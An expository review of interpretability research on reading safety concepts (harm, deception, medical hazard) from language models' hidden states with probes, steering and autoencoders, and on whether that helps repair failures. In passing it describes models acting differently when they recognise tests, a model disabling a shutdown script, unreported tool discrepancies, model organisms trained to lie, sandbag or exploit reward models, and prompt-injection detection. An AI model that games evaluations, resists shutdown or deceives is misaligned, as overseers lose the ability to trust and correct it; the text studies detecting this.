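# Reading safety concepts in language models' hidden representations, and whether it helps to repair failures

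## Hidden representations, safety failures and what counts as a repair

A language model is a neural network that continues text. As it turns a prompt into a reply, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, and interpretability research tries to work out what they represent. Some of this research looks for safety concepts, which are properties that matter for safe behaviour, such as harmfulness, deception or a medical hazard. Researchers can often tell from the hidden states alone whether such a concept is present. Many also hope that knowing where a model represents a concept will help them repair the model when it fails, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

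Medical triage gives a concrete case. A patient writes to a clinic about something urgent, and the model that sorts the messages answers as if it were routine. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran 400 patient cases through Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, and the model missed 79 of those. (The count depends on a keyword search of the replies; a more generous search cuts the misses to about 39.)

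The model may not have represented the danger at all, in which case it needs more medical knowledge. Or it may have represented the danger without this affecting the reply, in which case some link to the output is missing. The reply looks the same either way, but the hidden states seem to favour a missing link. A probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from hidden states whether a concept is present, separated the hazardous cases from the benign ones with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

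### From tokens to hidden states

A language model given the message "My chest hurts and my arm is numb" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume here that each of the eight words is one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of 3,584 numbers in Qwen 2.5 7B. At this stage, the vector for "numb" is the same whether the word describes an arm or a jaw after a visit to the dentist.

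The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 in this model. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings information into a token's vector from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step then works on each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes a correction and adds it on, so for token t at layer l:

h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + a(l, t) + m(l, t)

Here a is the contribution of attention and m is the contribution of the feed-forward step. The vector h(l, t) is the hidden state of token t at layer l. Each layer adds to a running sum called the token's residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for each of roughly 152,000 vocabulary entries and turns the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

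Attention at each token draws only on that token and those before it, so the hidden state at "chest" cannot contain anything about the arm. A sore chest or a numb arm alone has many harmless explanations, but the combination is worrying. The model can only combine the two towards the end of the sentence, probably after several layers of processing, so locating a concept means naming a token position as well as a layer. Even this short message produces 8 × 28 × 3,584 numbers, or about 800,000.

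Nobody expects to find one number among these that stands for "emergency". Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey of nearly 70 works, describe the assumption behind much of the research, the linear representation hypothesis: a concept such as harmfulness corresponds to a direction, a vector v in the space of hidden states. The dot product v·h then measures how strongly the concept is present in h. The same vector offers an obvious way to intervene, called steering, in which one adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

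h′ = h + αv

If v has length 1, the measured score rises by exactly α. This follows from algebra and holds for any direction, including a useless one. But whether the reply changes depends on what the later layers do with the altered vector.

### The case for looking inside

One reason to read a model's hidden states as well as its outputs is that outputs can mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. However, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being under evaluation from the hidden states, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The 0% result was clearly unreliable, but the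 8% was measured on a model with altered hidden states, so it takes a further inference to conclude that the unaltered model would behave the same way in real use.

Written reasoning can also leave things out. Current models usually write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn hidden states into ordinary sentences and another to turn the sentences back into hidden states. When they applied this to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model represented its situation as a test but didn't write that it was one. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of May and June* (2026), the descriptions pointed to test awareness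 in more than 5% of samples on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of them the model never mentioned it in writing. The noise floor, measured on ordinary deployment text, was 4%, so the weakest of those ten results may be little more than noise. The readings also moved in the predicted direction when the researchers steered the model or made the tests more realistic, which is more persuasive evidence.

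The problem is probably growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The most ambitious reason to read hidden representations is to repair failures. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, points out that developers can currently find jailbreaks only by chance or by searching for them. He writes that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. That is still a hope, but the Opus 4.6 audit had a more modest success. The model sometimes answered in Russian for no apparent reason, and the text descriptions of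 its hidden states helped the auditors trace this to malformed training data, which a developer can deal with directly.

Researchers can sometimes explain and repair a failure with simpler methods, though, without examining hidden representations. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working on a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like resistance to shutdown. They read the chain of thought and found that the model was confusing its instruction to finish the problems with its instruction to permit the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

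### Two laboratories change course

That investigation reflects a wider change at Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In December 2025 the team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Nanda and colleagues gave three reasons: models had become capable enough to make new questions testable, progress on full reverse-engineering had been disappointing, and most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, long chains of thought and agents in complex environments.

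Their main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders, networks that split hidden states into many features, only a few of which should be active at once. The team spent much of 2024 on them, largely improving how accurately they reconstructed hidden states, but later concluded that it had learned little from the reconstruction scores. It learned more from concrete tasks. For instance, the researchers had predicted that a probe built on a few interpretable features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. When the target is already known, they think a purpose-built dataset works better.

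One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton could not have written one. The team grants that this might be right and says its members disagree somewhat about it, but argues that the next researcher to join the field should lean towards practical work.

Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later, on 3 December 2026, but expressed less regret about the past and put more emphasis on the pressure of events. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now favours work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include declining monitorability and a run of real incidents, among them cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. After such an incident,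 someone has to establish the cause and explain it publicly, which often depends on knowing what the model was representing when it acted.

So both teams now want interpretability to show practical results. Diagnosing a failure, or detecting it as it happens, can be useful even if no one can repair it. The claim that locating a concept helps repair a failure is stronger and needs its own evidence.

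### The argument from location to repair

Spelled out, the claim rests on a chain of steps:

1. The model encodes the safety concept in its hidden states.
2. A readout can recover the concept from them.
3. The readout tracks the concept itself and not something that usually accompanies it.
4. The model's behaviour depends on what the readout tracks.
5. Changing the model there corrects the failure and little else.
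6. Locating the concept therefore supports repairs that are reliable and that people can understand.

Encoding alone shows little, because the patient's message already contains everything needed to spot the danger, and so, in some form, do the hidden states that the model computes from it. A successful readout also shows that a fairly simple procedure can extract this information. Readouts include probe scores, the text descriptions of Opus 4.6's hidden states, and the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a version of the lens that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

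A readout can score well on the triage cases for the wrong reason. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell invented cases from real ones would reach an AUROC of about 0.83 on this mix. The readout's 0.98 is well above that, so authorship is unlikely to explain all of it, but the score is still not a reliable measure of how well the model represents danger.

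An accurate readout doesn't show that the model uses what is being measured. A speedometer tracks a car's speed, but moving the needle doesn't change how fast the car goes. To find out whether behaviour depends on a direction in the model's hidden representations, researchers have to change that direction and see whether the behaviour changes. Even if the behaviour improves, they still need to compare the result with repairs that don't require locating the concept, such as a clearer prompt or ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. If those work as well, finding the concept was not what made the repair work.

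### Five tests of a repair

A repair here means a change to a model or its activations that corrects a failure and leaves correct behaviour intact. Five tests distinguish a good repair from one that worked by chance.

A repair has to correct a substantial share of failures. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) include an experiment on multiple-choice questions in which accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1% when the prompt stated a harmful intent. The researchers brought accuracy back to 93% by acting on a single feature they had located, recovering close to nine tenths of the loss.

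A repair has to preserve what already worked. A model that treats every message as an emergency misses nothing but is no use to a clinic. Similarly, a model that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks but prone to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In one arm of the triage study, which used a model with named medical concepts built into its architecture, Basu and colleagues corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of the 47 that the model had been catching, so it missed eight more hazards after the repair than before.

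The repair also has to work on inputs that weren't used to build it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. This is harder with jailbreaks, because the new inputs come from people looking for whatever the repair missed.

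Further training may also undo a repair. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a repaired triage model on its own records so that the replies match local procedure. If the repair edited the model's weights, fine-tuning may overwrite those edits. It can't overwrite a steering vector, which is stored outside the weights, but it may change how the model represents danger, and the old vector would then have little meaning. Developers update models often, so testing a repair only on the day it is made doesn't show that it will last.

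Finally, a developer should be able to explain why a repair works and use that explanation to predict where it will fail. In the multiple-choice example, if a feature tied to harmful intent pushes the model off the right answer, then acting on that feature should not help with questions the model never knew how to answer. It should also restore correct answers for users who do intend harm, which the developer may not want. The developer can check both predictions before release. A developer who reached the same 93% by fine-tuning on examples, without knowing why it worked, would have to find those cases by trial and error.

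## How a concept is read out of a model's hidden states

Before anyone can repair a failure by acting on a located concept, they have to locate it. The usual tool is a probe, partly because probes are cheap. The model computes its hidden states anyway, and a simple probe adds little more than one multiplication per number. A developer could also just ask the model, but its answer can be much worse than its hidden states allow. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) compared the two on the question of whether a piece of Python code was insecure. Five models answered correctly 49–52% of the time, no better than a coin, while probes on the same models reached 72–77%. (The probes had the advantage of training on similar code.)

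### Building a probe

Training a probe starts with texts that differ in the concept and, ideally, in nothing else. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built such a set for deception from 306 facts. Each fact appears twice, once after an instruction to be an honest assistant and once after an instruction to be a deceptive one, and is cut off five words before the end so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. They ran both versions through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and recorded the hidden states at one layer, using only the tokens of the fact. If they had included the instruction's tokens, a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting the word "deceptive".

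Each recorded hidden state h gets a label y, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. The probe then computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as a probability. This is ordinary logistic regression. Training goes through the examples and adjusts the weights by a small step η:

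w ← w + η(y − p)h

If the probe gives a deceptive case a probability of 0.2, then y − p is 0.8, and the probe's weights move towards that hidden state, which raises the score of similar hidden states. A case that the probe already classifies correctly and confidently barely changes the weights. The language model does not change during this training.

Researchers then test the probe on cases it was not trained on, which is especially important because hidden states are so long. The triage study had 400 cases and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. With that many weights, a probe can almost always separate 400 cases perfectly, even if the labels are random, so success on the training cases is no evidence that the probe has found the concept. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit this overfitting. With paired texts, they also have to put both members of a pair in the same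 set, training or test, or the test set will contain near-copies of the training data.

Developers may have very few examples of the behaviour they most want to catch. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples. On a spam task, adding 1,750 ordinary emails, rather than using equally few of each kind, raised AUROC by 0.045 on average for the five best probes. Doubling the positive examples with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but multiplying them by ten or twenty this way made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the generator's style. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so the result may not carry over to subtle misbehaviour.

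### What a score means in use

Suppose a probe gives three harmful cases scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign cases scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful case scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-benign pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It compares one harmful case with one benign case at a time, so it doesn't reflect how rare harmful cases are. That rarity matters once a developer picks a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a detector catches 95% of harmful cases and gives a false alarm on 1% of benign ones, and one case in 10,000 is harmful. In a million cases, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 benign ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall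 to roughly one in 10,500.

For this reason, researchers who build detectors for real use often report the share of harmful cases caught at a fixed, low rate of false alarms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) started from a probe for dangerous biology requests with an AUROC of 0.974, close to the maximum of 1. Their improved version still raised the share caught at 1% false alarms by more than a third. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind chose the threshold for a cyberattack detector by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also found that passing about 8% of cases, those the probe was uncertain about, to a language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although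 the error bars were wide.

### The difference in means

A simpler way to get a direction requires no training. Average the hidden states of the cases with the concept, average those without it, and subtract:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

The dot product d·h then gives each new case a score. With paired texts, the subtraction cancels whatever the two versions have in common.

This direction can differ from the probe's weights. As a simplified example, say each hidden state in the triage model had only two numbers. An urgent message adds 1 to the first number, and a routine one subtracts 1. A distressed tone adds 2 to both numbers, and a calm tone subtracts 2 from both.

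| Message | Hidden state | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, distressed | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Urgent, calm | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| Routine, distressed | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Routine, calm | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The urgent messages average (1, 0) and the routine ones (−1, 0), so the difference in means points along (1, 0), the direction in which this imaginary model adds urgency to its hidden states. This direction is a poor detector because it ranks a distressed routine message above a calm urgent one. A probe would learn weights along (1, −1), which cancel the tone and separate the messages perfectly, although the model never adds urgency in that direction.

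*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this interference and a correction for it, which multiplies the difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋, by Σ⁻¹. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together within each class. Someone who wants to change the model rather than monitor it may well prefer the uncorrected direction.

In practice the two directions are often close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.98 or 0.99 for compassion in two models, but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more. The difference in means tends to be more stable. In one English-language case in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*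 (2026), the agreement between directions computed from separate halves of the data was 0.858 for differences in means but only 0.516 for probe weights. A probe can evidently classify well even when another sample would have given it quite different weights, so it would be unwise to interpret the exact weights too closely.

### Choosing a layer and a token

Bajwa and Poesio tried all 32 of Llama's layers. Deception was easiest to read at layer 12, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) at layer 19, and whether a situation was high-stakes at layer 20. They suggest that more complex concepts take more layers to compute. To recognise sycophancy, for instance, the model has to combine what the reply says with whether the user's claim was true. This explanation is plausible, but three concepts, each with a different dataset, are weak evidence for it.

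Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that nobody knows the best layer in advance. Researchers can try every layer, but the best of 32 noisy scores is partly luck, so they have to choose the layer using different cases from those in the final test. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, avoid choosing a single layer by training a predictor at every layer and another that combines the results. Their method needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

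The choice of token matters just as much. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. They then measured how far each swap moved the model's answer from false towards true. In LLaMA-2-13B, the swaps that mattered were at the city's name, at the end of the statement including its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The hidden states at the city's name probably represent only the city, and those at the end of the prompt already contain the answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore looked for truth at the full stop, where the model seems to combine information from the whole statement. Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, but they can be easiest to read at different tokens of the same prompt.

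Many probes score every token and average the scores instead of relying on a single token. This works when the evidence is spread across the text. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, averaging detected high-stakes situations better than reading only the last token. It did worse for sycophancy, because their sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and usually differed only in the final word.

The loss can be much worse in long texts. Suppose a 20-token request for attack code is buried in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the rest of it ordinary code. If each token of the request scores 4 and every other token −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. In tests with Gemini, an averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues had trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. They switched to a probe that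 computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, and the misses on long prompts fell to 3%.

A long harmless text offers many chances for something to score high by accident. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tried relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens. It caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. In biology, He and colleagues found a similar weakness, where a few technical terms could set off an alarm in a legitimate discussion. They average the eight highest-scoring windows, so that one suspicious phrase is seldom enough to trigger an alarm.

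### Readouts that need fewer labels

All of these methods need someone to label the cases, which is difficult if nobody knows the right answer. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced, replaces the labels with a logical constraint. It takes pairs of opposite statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and fits a probe that gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

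(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term rewards probabilities that sum to 1, because exactly one of the two statements is true. A probe could satisfy that by always giving 0.5. The second term discourages this by making the loss 0.25 for the pair 0.5 and 0.5 but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. Before fitting, researchers subtract the average hidden state of each group of statements so that the probe cannot rely on detecting the word "not". The method finds an axis but does not identify which end means "true", and any other property that flips between the two statements would satisfy the formula equally well. Marks and Tegmark note that these probes have had trouble generalizing, especially in models that predict text one token at a time, as today's assistants do.

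Another approach is to look for units that already have a meaning. The simplest candidate is a single neuron, which is one number inside a layer's feed-forward step. Researchers can read it without fitting anything, by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and many concepts are spread across many neurons. Some researchers still work with neurons, for example in models trained to forget dangerous knowledge.

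Sparse autoencoders try to find better units. In the basic version, an encoder turns a hidden state into a longer list of features f, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ, where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero. Each feature has its own direction, a column of W_d, and researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person would recognise. Tyagi and Heimersheim used an autoencoder with 16,384 features for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. About 408 of those features were active at a time.

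None of this needs labels, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. Tyagi and Heimersheim did need labels to build a probe from the features. They compared each feature's average value in positive and negative cases, kept the 1,024 features with the largest differences, and fitted a linear probe to those.

The concept may also be missing from a sparse autoencoder's list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an exercise in which AI agents audited a model whose hidden motive was to exploit known flaws in the reward model, the system that scores replies during training. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive that connected them.

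Another method, the lens, takes the model's own final step, which turns a hidden state into scores for words, and applies it to hidden states from earlier layers. Earlier layers may represent things differently, so newer lenses first translate the hidden state, using a mapping trained to match the model's eventual prediction rather than human labels. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) made this training efficient enough to fit 482 lenses to one 70-billion-parameter model. A lens can still only produce a list of words or pieces of words.

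### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic published in May 2026 produce whole sentences. Both of the models they use start as copies of the model under study. Each training step works as follows:

1. Record a hidden state h from a middle-to-late layer while the original model processes some text.
2. Insert h into a fixed prompt in place of one token's vector. The first copy, the verbalizer, writes an explanation z of a few short paragraphs.
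3. Give z, and nothing else, to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Compute the error ‖h − ĥ‖². Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour explanations that lead to smaller errors.

The error does not depend on whether z is readable, and in some early runs z drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and they penalise the verbalizer for straying too far from that starting point. They measure success as the share of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average hidden state and 1 is perfect. Training on the summaries alone reaches 0.3–0.4, and the full training reaches 0.6–0.8.

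The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that such a readout is most useful for concepts nobody would think to train a probe for, such as "this user is secretly Russian". In five conversations where the model switched languages, the explanations referred to the eventual language well before the switch and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, these references began before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word did not trigger the switch. The researchers eventually found malformed training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language.

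In another test, the model was given an arithmetic problem and a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

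The readout can also miss concepts. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the readout showed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own writing did. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from replies thousands of tokens long, but the readout showed no sign of this awareness even at tokens right next to the written remark about being tested.

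The explanations also contain many invented claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' explanations had no support in the source text or contradicted it. One explanation of a sentence about a singer's real name gave three different wrong names. This measure may be somewhat harsh, since a correct account of something the model had inferred could count as unsupported. Still, another language model could use the same explanations to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

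The explanations can be both very informative and very unreliable. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is to be expected, because the training rewards text that identifies a hidden state, whether or not the text describes that state correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related method whose explanations picked out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes classified the same hidden states better.

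Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also treat the details of these explanations with caution. They give more weight to general themes and to claims that recur over several tokens, and they use other methods to check what the explanations suggest. Each explanation runs to about 500 tokens, so generating one for every token a model handles would take too much compute, whereas a probe can score them all.

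### What "linearly encoded" claims

Probes, differences in means and sparse autoencoders all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, but people use the phrase "linearly encoded" for claims of different strength. A weaker claim is that, in one set of texts, a single weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state separates the cases with a concept from those without it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), an AUROC of 1.0 means that this separation is perfect at the layer tested.

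A stronger claim is that the same direction represents the concept in every context. Marks and Tegmark found that this depends on the size of the model. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite one, so a probe trained on the first kind would tend to label true statements of the second kind as false and false ones as true. In the 70-billion-parameter version, both kinds separated along a common direction. They suspect that smaller models represent something shallower than truth, such as how closely two words are associated.

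A concept may also need more than one direction, or a curved boundary. A dose of medicine can be dangerous because it is too high or too low, so if dose size varies along a single direction, no single cut-off separates safe doses from dangerous ones. Beaglehole and colleagues use nonlinear predictors partly for this reason, with mixed results. On one test of detecting false statements by language models, their best single-layer predictor was right 82% of the time, compared with 71% for logistic regression. On another, logistic regression did slightly better.

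Even a perfect linear readout does not show whether the model uses the direction being read. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the parts of a model where a behaviour is most visible need not be the parts where an intervention changes it most.

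## Which safety concepts have been read out, and how accurately

Researchers have reported AUROCs similar to the triage probe's 0.98 for detecting harmful content, lies and sabotage by AI agents. The tests behind these scores vary much more than the scores do. For a probe trained on lies about geography, detecting lies about chemistry is easy, but detecting an agent secretly copying files it should leave alone is much harder.

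### Harmful content

Developers often screen for harmful content with guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to read a prompt or reply and write a verdict such as "unsafe". Reading harmfulness from an ordinary model's hidden states would take less compute.

In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) look for the layer where safe and unsafe texts are easiest to tell apart and fit a linear classifier there. They tested this in eight domains, including law, finance and human resources, and in 16 languages other than English. The tasks included detecting toxic language and unsafe requests. They conclude that a single direction at one layer separates safe from unsafe text, and that reading this direction is more robust than asking a guard model to classify the text.

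How well a single direction works across languages may depend on the model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared features that respond to harm with features that respond to the language of the text. In Llama and Qwen models, the two overlapped most in the late layers, where the safety signal was strongest. In Gemma, the overlap largely disappeared in those layers. A harm direction fitted to English text might therefore transfer better to other languages in Gemma than in Llama, although feature overlap is only indirect evidence of how a classifier would perform.

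Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, combine many layers instead of choosing one. Their detector, SIREN, averages each layer's hidden states over all tokens and fits a linear probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. It keeps only the numbers with the largest weights, which the paper calls safety neurons. It then multiplies the numbers from layer l by

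α(l) = (f(l) − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

where f(l) is how well that layer's probe did on validation data. The best layer counts fully and the worst drops out. A small neural network makes the final decision from what remains. Few of the numbers seem to be necessary: in Llama 3.2 1B, a version that used 571 of 32,706 scored 84.0, compared with 85.7 for a version that used them all.

These scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught. Jiao and colleagues compute F1 for the harmful and the safe class separately and average the two, so 100 is perfect. They compared SIREN with guard models that started from the same base models, using the average over seven benchmarks:

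| Base model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN had an advantage here because it trained on the training portions of all seven benchmarks, while the guard models ran as released. The benchmarks define harm differently, and SIREN could learn each definition. On one benchmark, for example, 90% of the smaller Llama guard's alarms were correct, but it caught only 54% of the harmful cases, as one would expect from a model with a narrower definition of harm. Even so, the Qwen guards beat SIREN on two of the seven benchmarks.

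A fairer comparison used a benchmark that SIREN had not trained on. The team behind the Qwen guards built it from reasoning that three other models wrote in response to harmful prompts. SIREN still beat the guard models on all three sets of reasoning, by an average of 11.2 points at the 8B size. It also caught more harmful cases in unfinished text than a Qwen guard designed to check such text.

On Qwen3 4B, the best single-layer probes scored about 79, roughly 4 points below the guard model, and combining layers added about 8 points. The best layers were in the middle, and the last layer did worse. Model size hardly mattered. SIREN scored almost as well on a model with 0.6 billion parameters as on one with 8 billion, so even a very small model apparently represents harmful content well enough for a classifier to find it.

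Prompt injection is less straightforward. An attacker hides an instruction in material that the model is only supposed to process, such as an email or a web page. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a method that looks for injections in a model's attention patterns, which is closely related to reading its hidden states. The method uses a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, which its developers select using synthetic text from GPT-4. It reached a nearly perfect average AUROC of 0.97 on a simple set of single prompts, but only 0.57 on a set in which agents carry out tasks with tools. A modified version scored 0.05 higher on the agent tasks and 0.02 lower on the simple prompts.

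### Lies on instruction

People can usually tell whether a text is harmful by reading it, but lies are harder to identify because they depend on what the speaker believes. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may be lying or mistaken. Researchers usually address this by instructing a model to lie about facts it demonstrably knows.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained a linear probe in much the same way as Bajwa and Poesio. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while raising false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction didn't change the probe's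 scores, so it ranked replies as well as before, but the detection rate is the figure that matters most to someone who wants to use the probe.

Cooney and colleagues then tested the method much more widely. They took trivia questions that a model could answer and collected an honest reply to each, along with a reply to a prompt that encouraged lying through pressure, a role to play or a plain instruction. They did this with 31 open models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and compared four detectors:

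- the Apollo probe
- their own "did you lie?" probe, which asks the model that question and reads the hidden state at its yes or no
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a reply and looks for unusual patterns in the model's probabilities
- another language model that reads the reply and the chain of thought.

All four tended to be more accurate on more capable models. The rank correlations between accuracy and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. This is encouraging because it suggests that lies don't become harder to read as models improve, although all of the lies tested were prompted.

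### Lies that come from training

Training could also teach a model to lie without any instruction in the prompt. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues argue that many existing model organisms may not be lying. A model trained to deny a secret might have learned to give the denial automatically, with no hidden belief for a probe to find.

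They therefore built 13 new ones from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type acts on a hidden belief that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. The researchers discarded any reply in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, when a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model chose the feminine "allée". The gender models built on the newer Qwen acted on the trained belief in 78% of such unfamiliar cases, so they had probably learned more than an automatic response.

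The detectors did much worse on these models than on instructed lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

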